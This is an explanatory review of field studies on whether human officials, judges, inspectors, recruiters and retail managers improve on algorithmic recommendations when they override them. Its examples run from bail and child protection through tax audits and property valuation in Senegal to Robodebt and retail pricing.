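Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered and take the result to mean that such tools are far from transforming criminal justice. The result does count against a large benefit. But the recommendation changed the judge's overall agreement with it by only about one case in 18, so even good advice had little chance to improve her decisions. With about 945 hearings in each half, the trial could easily have missed a gain in accuracy of two or three percentage points. The judge may also have learned from the recommendations and applied their logic to cases where she saw none, which would shrink the difference between the two halves.

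The trial never let the tool decide by itself, so the data give only upper and lower limits on how well it would have performed alone. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on the trial, explains why with an example from lending. A company wanted to test an AI system on its loan officers' past decisions, but it had no repayment records for loans that the officers had refused and the system would have approved.

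The missing cases are thus those in which the system is more lenient than the person. Dane County had few of them because the tool was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and she imposed it in about 25%. She demanded cash where the tool would have accepted a signature in only 70 of the 948 hearings (7.4%) where she saw its recommendation. If both kinds of error count equally, the gap between the best and worst case for the tool under D'Amour's formula is twice that share, or about 15 percentage points. Combining the two halves of the trial narrows the range further.

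From this, Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, whether or not she had its help. It would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. They also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse than she did. The preprint dates from 2024, so that result is weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

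These findings all come from interim data from one county and, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues, one judge. Cash bail is also not the same as detention, since some defendants pay and go home. *Triage Score* (2026) applies a similar three-way comparison to a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, which should help show how far the Dane County findings apply elsewhere.

### Do the two studies conflict?

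The two studies test the tools at different thresholds, so their results are not directly comparable, though at face value the first suggests that a city should let its formula decide and the second suggests that a county should not. Angelova and colleagues adjust the formula until it releases as many people as the judge does. Ben-Michael and colleagues keep the tool's own threshold, at which it recommends cash bail much more often than the judge imposes it.

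In an invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released. The judge detains 20 people, 8 of whom would have offended. The formula ranks people better than she does, so 10 of the 20 people it scores as riskiest would have offended. However, applying its official threshold would mean detaining 40 people, 15 of whom would have offended.

| | Detained | Harmless people detained | Offenders released | Total errors |
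|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Formula at the judge's release rate | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Formula at its own threshold | 40 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

The formula makes fewer errors than the judge under the first study's method (20 to her 24) but more under the second study's method (30). Both results are correct, and they describe the same judge and formula.

An equation that D’Amour derives for the two halves of the trial helps to connect the methods, because the same arithmetic holds for any two ways of deciding. Let l be the harm of detaining a harmless person, relative to that of releasing an offender. When one way of deciding replaces another,

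change in harm = (1 + l) × (change in offenders released) − l × (change in people released).

If the number of people released stays the same, the second term disappears, and the better predictor does less harm whatever the value of l. If that number changes, which one does less harm depends on l. In the example, replacing the judge with the formula at its own threshold releases 7 fewer offenders and 20 fewer people overall. Harm rises by 6 if l = 1, but falls by half a unit if l is one half, meaning that releasing an offender is twice as bad as detaining a harmless person.

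The Dane County result therefore partly reflects the county's choice of threshold. It does not show whether the PSA would rank defendants better than the judge if it recommended cash bail only as often as she imposes it. If the tool's main fault is that it is too harsh, officials could correct this by changing the matrix that turns scores into recommendations.

The threshold may not be the only explanation. The mid-Atlantic city built its formula from its own cases and updated it several times, while several states share the PSA. About one judge in ten in the mid-Atlantic city beat the formula, and the Dane County judge may be as skilled as they were. A trial with one judge can't show whether her colleagues would do as well, and the first study gives some reason to doubt that they would.

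Angelova and colleagues never observe judges without the algorithm, so they can't tell whether it helped them. The Dane County trial has better evidence on that question, but some older work is more positive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools. The reviewers rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far. That seems fair, but it doesn't rule out large effects from automation, which hardly any court has tried.

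### Judges who want something else

Both studies evaluate judges on how well they predict misconduct, but a judge may release a father of three because she thinks the risk is worth taking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. If such considerations drive most overrides, the misconduct figures are a poor measure of judges' skill.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether such goals could explain their results, even though the law in the mid-Atlantic city rules out most of them at the bail stage. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, so it seems unlikely that the weaker judges were concentrating on serious crime. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the formula, compared with 90% without the weighting. Nor does trading accuracy for racial fairness explain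 the weaker judges' results. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the formula between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend, but the judges who were fairer in this sense also tended to be more accurate.

They also compared judges with the formula separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the severity of the charge. A judge who is lenient towards young people should still rank young defendants well against one another. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the formula. This test would miss a preference based on something outside those categories, such as a sick parent at home. But such preferences could explain the main result only if they were strong and common among the weaker judges and much rarer among the better ones, who override just as often.

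Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan assumed less about what judges want and still estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with the 90% in the mid-Atlantic city, because it is a minimum and measures something different. A model improved on the judges when it took over only the decisions where they make such mistakes. When it took over every decision, the results were ambiguous and depended on what one assumes about the goals of bail policy.

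Judges may also want to protect themselves. Albright suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation may influence judges by changing the consequences they could face for a decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) look at evidence from judicial elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes are High*.

The objection is strongest at sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue other goals too. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges often overrode it, and its influence declined over time. In a simulation where judges always followed its recommendations to divert people from prison, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi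 point out that the simulation assumes prisoners would reoffend at the same rate as released people with the same score. This treats judges' private information as worthless, so the true increase in reoffending could be larger if judges were imprisoning the people more likely to reoffend than others with the same score.

Even with perfect data, the simulation couldn't show whether those overrides were mistakes. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, but a judge who imprisoned one anyway may have thought the crime deserved it. The pattern of overrides offers some evidence. Stevenson and Doleac found that it depended on the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, and a judge could defend some of that leniency, for instance by arguing that young people are less to blame for their crimes. Black offenders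 got longer sentences, which no lawful purpose of sentencing can justify.

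## Do officials in tax, inspection and child protection do better than the algorithm?

In two large field experiments in Senegal, tax inspectors chose better audits than a risk formula did, but officials who valued property for the same tax administration did much worse than a formula. The economist Bassirou Sarr worked on both experiments, so the difference probably comes from the officials' tasks rather than from one research team favouring people and another favouring machines.

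### Which firms to audit

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms that were small or had recently been audited, but no fixed criteria. From 2018, a formula chose about half of the audits in participating tax centres. The formula, described in *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), compares a firm's tax returns with customs data, payments from the state and reports from the firm's trading partners. Four indicators measure discrepancies between these records, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its imports and state contracts imply. Another six measure anomalies, such as a much lower profit margin than similar firms report. The formula gives points for each irregularity and counts discrepancies more heavily, since a low margin may only mean a bad year. It then adds up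 the points over four years and ranks the firms in each tax centre.

The researchers set the weights by judgement because they wanted inspectors to understand the score and because the tax administration had few past audit results in digital form to train a model on. An early machine-learning version predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators did.

The inspectors chose audits better than the formula did. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of the results, reports that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion than those the inspectors chose, and that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, possibly because the same inspectors still visited the firms and had the same opportunities to take a bribe.

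An abstract of the same study that Bachas and colleagues published through the Centre for Economic Policy Research gives higher figures, 89% less evasion and a gap of 18 points, as did an earlier copy of the World Bank's abstract. The lower figures appear in the World Bank's current abstract and in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), so they are the better ones to use. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked the study for the World Bank, re-ran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text, so a calculation error is unlikely. Still, because the estimate has moved from 89% to 47%, it is more reliable on which method did better than on the size of the gap.

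The inspectors probably did better partly because they chose larger firms. In the 2022 paper, which relied on incomplete records, the firms they chose declared 53% more turnover on average than those the formula chose. The formula counted low declared turnover as a warning sign. For example, a small firm might have an 80% chance of hiding 5 million CFA francs in tax, and a large firm a 30% chance of hiding 50 million. A formula based on signs of irregularity would rank the small firm first, but auditing the large one would bring in 15 million on average, compared with 4 million from the small one.

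Firm size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, the tax administration could simply change the formula to favor large firms. Bachas and colleagues estimate in the 2025 paper that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so the inspectors seem to have known things that the available data didn't contain.

### The audits that nobody carried out

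The inspectors in the Senegal experiment had no formal power to strike a firm off the formula's list, but they could leave the audit undone. Their spreadsheets labelled the cases they hadn't chosen "New methods", so they could tell which ones these were. The researchers shuffled each inspector's list, and the head of the tax administration told staff to work through it in order, but nobody could make them do so. An inspector who keeps putting off a case until the year ends has overridden the formula, but no record shows it. The IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth, calls implementation the main bottleneck in the experiment.

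These silent overrides could account for much of the gap. Suppose inspectors carry out 60 of every 100 audits they chose themselves and 43 of every 100 that the formula chose. If all completed audits uncover the same amount of evasion and skipped audits count as zero, the formula's list yields 28% less because inspectors skipped more of it. For the gap to reach 47%, completed audits from the formula's list would also have to uncover 26% less on average.

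Skipping a case may have been the right decision. An inspector who knows a firm well may see that an audit would find nothing useful and spend her time on other cases. Another may skip a case because the firm is unfamiliar and the work looks tedious. Nobody knows what the missing audits would have found, which is the selective labels problem again.

The 2022 paper has some evidence for both explanations. Inspectors were more likely to open audits of larger firms, as expected if they were seeking revenue. But at almost every firm size, they were less likely to open the formula's cases than their own. For a random sample of desk audits, which inspectors do from the office, the researchers also supplied the firm's data in a readable form or a list of its main risks. This made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly raise what they found, which suggests that they skipped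 some audits partly because of the effort involved.

The label "new methods" may have made matters worse, because it also covered desk audits that the researchers had picked at random. These made up roughly a fifth to a third of the desk cases under that label. An inspector who had opened a few pointless cases had some grounds to distrust the rest, including those the formula had flagged for good reason.

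### What a house is worth

Senegal taxes property on its annual rental value, which the tax administration often cannot look up. Most rental agreements are informal, owners rarely report sales, and addresses are too vague to match records. Between June 2021 and April 2023, the administration sent officials with tablets through Dakar to build a new tax roll. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two equal groups.

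In one group, officials valued each property by their own judgement, as they had always done. In the other, they recorded features of the building, and a formula combined these with satellite data to produce a value. According to a World Bank blog post on the project, officials recorded 18 features, including the type of fence and whether there was a balcony. For the second group, Knebelmann and colleagues also calculated values with a formula that used only location and built area, so the officials had no influence on the result.

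Certified assessors then valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark. The average gap between the valuation and the assessor's figure was 45% smaller for the first formula than for officials, and 56% smaller for the formula without officials' inputs.

The officials undervalued property in general and expensive property most of all, which favoured wealthy owners. The tax code implies a tax rate of 4.4% of rental value on the cheapest fifth of properties and 8.6% on the most expensive fifth. Under the officials' valuations, the rates were 3.8% and 1.7%. The formulas raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2% with officials' inputs and 6.6% without them. Owners of similar houses also got very different bills, and which official visited explained 34% of the variation in the valuation gap.

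Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign that bribery explained the low valuations. Officials also undervalued expensive properties when they worked from photographs in an exercise where nobody could gain from a low figure. In the field, they undervalued expensive properties to a similar degree whether or not they had met the owner. They seem mostly not to have known what the houses were worth. They were also biased. When the researchers described an owner as retired, officials valued the same photographed property 31% lower, even though retired people in the area did not have cheaper houses or lower incomes.

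The formula without officials' inputs did better even though it had less information. It had fitted the assessors' values less well during calibration, but in the field officials entered some of the building features wrongly, and these errors did more harm than the extra detail did good. In Dakar, letting the formula decide and having officials supply the facts was better than discretion but worse than leaving the officials out, though many agencies would see this arrangement as a safe compromise.

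Knebelmann and colleagues found that adding the officials' inputs to the algorithm would not have improved it substantially, although combining two estimates can help even when one is less accurate. More training, more experience or stricter selection of staff wouldn't have helped much either.

The officials were still less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties. They also came much closer to the algorithm's accuracy when they met the owner or when the property was rented, presumably because somebody could tell them the rent. If the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend using officials' judgement for the cheapest fifth of properties and the formula without officials' inputs for the rest. An agency would first have to identify the cheapest fifth, most likely from the formula's own estimates.

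The researchers calibrated the formulas on 4,916 assessor valuations and then judged them against assessor valuations, which may have favoured the formulas. To check, they tested the formulas on properties left out of the calibration and also recalibrated them on property values from their own surveys. The recalibrated formulas predicted less well but still beat the officials. Only one assessor valued each property, so nobody can tell how much the assessors would have disagreed with one another. If the assessors share a bias, the formulas have learned it and are scored as accurate for repeating it, though the bias would have to be very large to explain a gap this size.

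### Why one formula won and the other lost

Knebelmann and colleagues point to two differences between the experiments. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, and the designers of the audit formula could not calibrate it on true evasion because they could not observe evasion beforehand. The tasks and the available data also differed. Two experiments are too few to separate the effects of at least four differences, but the results within each experiment give some clues.

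Calibration clearly matters. The property formulas were fitted to thousands of correct answers, or the closest available substitutes, whereas the audit formula was based on its designers' beliefs about what evasion looks like. But calibration can't fully explain the difference, because a trained model would have improved the audits only moderately, according to the 2025 paper, and the property formulas still did better when they were fitted to rougher survey values.

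The data seem at least as important. Location and built area predict much of a house's value, and both are visible from above, whereas firms try to hide tax evasion. Customs records, state payments and other third-party data covered only about 28% of taxpayers in Senegal. Where such records existed, the formula was more likely than the inspectors to choose firms where an audit would uncover evasion, and where they didn't exist it was less likely. This result comes from the preliminary 2022 paper, but it is better evidence about the role of data than any comparison between audits and houses, because it compares firms within one experiment, with the same inspectors and formula.

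The tasks also required different kinds of knowledge. An inspector who can do 20 audits needs to know of only 20 good targets among thousands of firms. A tax roll needs a value for every house, so an official who knows only a few streets well will still get most houses wrong. Inspectors specialise by sector or area and find out what their audits uncovered. The officials in Dakar had no reliable prices to learn from, so they could value houses badly for years without anyone correcting them.

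Finally, the audit formula depended on the inspectors whose judgment it was being compared with. It could choose a firm, but an inspector had to open the case and work on it properly before any money was recovered. The formula without officials' inputs, by contrast, could produce a valuation without anyone's cooperation.

### Inspectors who depart from a good list

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which a city department tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect, one much more sophisticated than the other. Both predicted violations substantially better than the department's usual method, whereas the list that inspectors ignored in Senegal was worse than their own. The city department's decisions still did not improve, because inspectors used their authority to override the recommendations. They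 did so partly to serve the department's other aims, but the overrides did not improve outcomes.

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed staff at 55 departments. Some had run pilots that used data to prioritise inspections, but all of them left inspectors with considerable authority over what to inspect. A department that gives inspectors this much authority can buy a better algorithm and gain almost nothing from it.

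An accurate prediction can also be useless to an inspector. The IGC describes research on tax returns in an Indian state, where machine learning accurately identified ghost firms, which exist only on paper. Better identification did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because the models were trained on proxies that only partly matched violations that officials could legally act on. An official may be right to ignore such a flag if she knows she could not prove the case.

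Inspectors' judgement does have some value. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India that agreed to assign extra factory inspections at random. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator targeted itself. In the researchers' model, the regulator's own choices cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. But random selection is much easier to beat than a decent formula, and the same study found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. The inspectors used the information they had well, and better monitoring would have helped them more than extra freedom.

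### Should somebody visit this child?

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives her a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. She also knows what the caller said, which the score leaves out. For some of the highest-scoring cases, the default is to investigate, and she needs a supervisor's approval not to.

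For a time the tool malfunctioned and showed the wrong score for some families, which gave researchers a rare chance to test overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score workers saw with the score the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they must have noticed that the number didn't fit what else they knew about the family.

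This is good evidence that people can protect an agency against a broken tool, but weaker evidence that they improve on a working one. A glitch can give a high risk score to a family with nothing alarming in its file, and an experienced worker will find that odd. When a working tool makes a mistake, the score fits the records but the records are misleading or incomplete, so the mistake is harder to spot.

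*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that following Allegheny County's algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children that the agency investigated. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the same tool reduced the disparities between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. These findings are compatible because the first study compared the workers' decisions with the algorithm alone, while the second measured the effect of introducing the tool.

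Both findings can be true, because the first study compares workers who have the tool with the tool alone, and the second compares them with workers who don't have it. If both are right, workers and the tool together treated Black and white children more equally than either would have separately. This is a reasonable inference but not an established result, because the two studies don't use identical measures. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily better, since an agency could close it by investigating the wrong children. Cheng and colleagues found more mixed effects on accuracy, while Rittenhouse's analysis of false positives and false negatives suggests that the tool made both Black and white children better off.

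Randomised trials also give some support to combining human judgement with an algorithm. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether the workers who screened reports to a US child protection agency could see an algorithm's score. Children whose cases were screened with the score available had fewer hospital visits for injuries afterwards. The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that it led them to concentrate on other details of the report, which is roughly what a designer would hope for if people are kept in the process because they have information the algorithm lacks.

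Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied a later stage, the investigation. Over 14 months in Northampton County, for a random subset of 4,752 referrals, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The drop in reports may overstate the benefit somewhat, because a child in foster care is no longer at home to be the subject of another report about that home. It also doesn't measure the harm that removal can do to a child.

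Neither trial tested the algorithm by itself, so neither shows whether an agency should let its staff overrule the score. In child protection, the evidence on that question comes from the accident in Allegheny County and some reconstructions of what the tool would have done alone.

How workers use the score may explain why it mainly affects the riskiest cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. This is sensible up to a point, since a worker learns little from a middling score that she wouldn't have assumed anyway. But it means that when workers' decisions agree with middling scores, the agreement isn't evidence that they used the tool.

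County-level data are harder to interpret. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) studied 121 counties in eight US states and found that maltreatment confirmations among investigated children fell by around 1% after agencies adopted risk tools. The fall was concentrated among children with fairly low risk profiles and among Black and Hispanic children. *Routinized Deference* (2025), an unpublished working paper, finds a substantial decline in confirmed cases after adoption and attributes it to overworked staff who defer to the algorithm and stop analysing cases for themselves. Fewer confirmations could mean that workers wrongly accuse fewer parents, or that they miss more abuse. Eiermann's finding about low-risk children fits the first explanation a little better, but only data on what later happened to the children could show which is right.

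### When the check comes after the decision

In all the cases so far, an official was involved before a score had any serious consequence for a family or firm. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when no official is involved. From the mid-2010s until 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

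Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, loses her job and claims benefits for the next six months. She truthfully reports no income in the 13 fortnights of her claim. The system spreads her A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each, and counts A$13,000 as unreported income. Anyone who looked at her payslips would quickly see that she earned all the money before her claim began.

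Before the scheme, officers usually made that sort of check themselves, by asking the employer. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people.

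The removal of officers was only part of the problem, because the averaging rule was itself at fault. Officials had sometimes averaged income by hand before the scheme, and a reviewer who believed that averaging was acceptable would have approved the same debts. Ministers and senior officials should have withdrawn the rule instead of relying on anyone to correct it case by case. But the officers' checks had limited the damage. An agency that removes such checks to save money also loses a source of information, because an office whose staff keep finding the same error has a chance of noticing that the method is wrong.

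Britain repeated part of this mistake in 2025. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records appeared to show that they had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday. The Guardian and the Northern Irish news site The Detail reported that autumn that some parents had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the British records showed a departure and no return. Others had booked a flight and never taken it. HMRC stopped the payments before it wrote to the parents asking them to prove that they still lived in the United Kingdom.

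Even if travel records are almost always right, most of the suspensions based on them can be wrong, because very few families who fly abroad are emigrating. Suppose 1,000 families on child benefit leave the country, 10 of them for good, and the records miss 2% of returns. The system then flags the 10 emigrant families and about 20 that have come home, so two suspensions in three are wrong. If 15 of those 20 families have a parent on a British payroll, and none of the emigrants do, checking payroll records before suspending benefit leaves 15 flags, of which 10 are right.

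HMRC held that payroll data itself. It had used the data in its pilot, then dropped the check to speed things up. After the complaints, it apologised, brought the check back and said it would give families a month to reply before stopping their payments. These changes moved the check to before the suspension, so that a mistake leads to an unnecessary letter instead of a family losing its benefit. They didn't require a better algorithm or more skilled staff.

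## Do managers' overrides help or hurt the firm?

A company can judge its managers' overrides by profit or by how long new workers stay, which avoids some of the disputes about goals that complicate judging overrides in bail and child protection. It can also ignore the overrides in some of its stores and compare the results with those in other stores, a test that few courts would allow. Retailers have done this for both stock and prices. The evidence on hiring is less direct, because the main study had to compare recruiters who overrode often with those who overrode less.

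### Hiring against the test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover is expensive because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training. Applicants fill in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rates them green, yellow or red. Recruiters see the rating but may hire whomever they like.

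The rating predicts how long people stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. An early abstract by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, covering 131 locations, reported that testing raised completed tenure by about 15%. The 2017 revision reports a gain of 14% for completed jobs, and just over 25% after allowing for people still in the job when the data ended.

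A recruiter makes an exception when she hires a yellow applicant over a green one from the same pool, or a red one over a yellow or green one. The number of exceptions depends partly on who applies, so Hoffman and colleagues divide it by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for four jobs, and the recruiter hires three greens and one yellow. Passing over two greens for the yellow counts as two exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 20, the most possible, so her exception rate is 10%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

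To find out whether exceptions reflected error or private information, Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters by how often they overruled the test. Among recruiters at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with hires' tenure that was 6% to 7% shorter. If recruiters had overruled the test only when they had learned something useful in an interview, those who did so more often would have been better informed, and their hires would have stayed longer. The test also helped less where recruiters often ignored it. It lengthened tenure by just over 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

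Some recruiters may have made many exceptions because their green applicants were weak. This can be tested by comparing the people they chose first with the greens they passed over who were hired from the same pool in a later month. Those greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. When a recruiter chose a red applicant first, the greens and yellows hired later stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red. People hired by recruiters who made many exceptions were also no more productive, based on the quarter or so of hires with data on output per hour, so there is no sign that these recruiters accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

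This is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a firm banned them. The data record hires but not job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had declined an offer appears to have overruled the test. This is less likely in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, and the result held there too. Recruiters who make many exceptions may also be worse at choosing among the greens, and a ban wouldn't change that.

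A negative correlation can also arise when some exceptions are valuable. Suppose two recruiters each make 10 exceptions for good reasons, and the second makes another 20 on a hunch. The second recruiter's hires will leave sooner on average, but a ban would prevent 20 good exceptions as well as 20 bad ones. In an early abstract, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that recruiters make exceptions because they are biased, "not because they are better informed", and that firms could gain by limiting discretion. In the 2017 revision they say only that bias or error is often part of the reason, which fits the evidence better. They also warn that a manager's impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs, or when she will supervise the people she hires, which the recruiters they studied generally didn't do.

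### Parts the software would have dropped

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) tested overrides at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from stores where they sold poorly, to free shelf space for other products. Buyers at head office rejected more than half of these removals. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer then followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

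The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

New parts have no sales history, so the software has little data on them, but buyers can ask their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually takes it to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts from the same manufacturers that supply the retailer. Those manufacturers see which new parts are failing before the retailer has sold many. Buyers told Kesavan and Kushwaha that they talked with suppliers about this all the time. Such conversations add little when a part already has ten years of sales records.

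A large gain on a few products can have little effect on the average. If new parts brought in 5% of profit and overrides raised that profit by 23%, total profit would rise by only about 1.2%. A 7.3% loss from overrides on everything else would then be enough to produce the overall loss of 5.77%.

Store managers can also change when goods arrive. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic ordering, managers constantly delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none.

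### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, describes a newer field experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change only the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, not the rest of the calculation. Profits were 4.92% higher than with full automation.

The 24 merchants changed the forecast for about four in five of the established products, but the 10% of products with the highest gross margin accounted for about two thirds of the net gain. In the third and fourth deciles from the bottom, the algorithm earned more without the merchants. The gain per product was larger for products from big suppliers and much larger for new products, though only 521 of the 17,476 products in the study were new.

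The contrast with the earlier experiment suggests that letting people correct an input is safer than letting them replace the decision. A merchant who expects higher demand can raise the forecast, and the algorithm still calculates how much stock that justifies. But the two experiments tested different decisions, which may be why their results differed. Officials' inputs made the property formula in Dakar worse, whereas the merchants may have been adding information that the sales data lacked.

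The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues gives a condition for an adjustment to help. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The second term is noise that the merchant adds, and the third is negative if she tends to adjust in the direction that corrects the algorithm's errors. Leaving aside any constant bias, she improves the forecasts only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). Even a merchant with private information can therefore make forecasts worse if her adjustments are erratic enough. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance was −2,065, so the net effect was a reduction of about 1,770 (2,361 − 2 × 2,065).

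An adjustment to a single forecast helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the algorithm's error. If the algorithm forecasts 100 units and customers buy 120, any increase of less than 40 improves the forecast, and any reduction makes it worse.

In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied managers' adjustments to automated forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, whereas small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that managers were too optimistic about sales. Size probably matters because people usually have a reason for a large change, such as a promotion or the loss of a big customer, but may make a small one only because they feel they ought to do something.

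Size isn't a reliable guide everywhere, though. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites a study by Tan and Staats in which departures from a prescribed process helped only if they were small. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which combines a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited adjustments. Adjustments also take staff time, as the textbook chapter *Human judgment* notes, so one that leaves accuracy unchanged still leaves the firm slightly worse off.

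More accurate forecasts don't always bring more profit, because an error costs a shop more on some products than on others. In the spare-parts experiment, the merchants' adjustments raised profit more for large suppliers' products than for small suppliers', although accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups, and by too little to be sure the improvement was real.

### Discounts and clearance sales

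At Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and the price takes effect unless somebody changes it. Category managers, who each look after part of the range, can override the price, but only to lower it. A manager's discount applies in every country. During the period studied, overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

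Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested these overrides in two experiments. To limit the risk to the company, the first covered only overrides that looked unpromising. They ranked the overrides by the difference between Zalando's forecast profit margins at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. They then took the bottom half, about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked the discounts on a random share of them for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Blocking the discounts raised prices by about a third and reduced sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, but it increased profit by 237%.

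That percentage is so high partly because there was little profit to begin with, which can make a modest gain in euros a very large percentage. When Huelden and colleagues split these products into two groups by predicted quality, one group's losses under the managers' discounts offset profits in the other.

The second experiment covered the whole range, some 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked all overrides on a random share of them for 13 days. Among products with an override, blocking it raised prices by about 14% and reduced revenue by 38%. Profit fell by 13%, but the standard error was 8.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. When Huelden and colleagues blocked only the higher-ranked half of the overrides, profit fell by about 32%, while blocking only the lower-ranked half raised it by about 10%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

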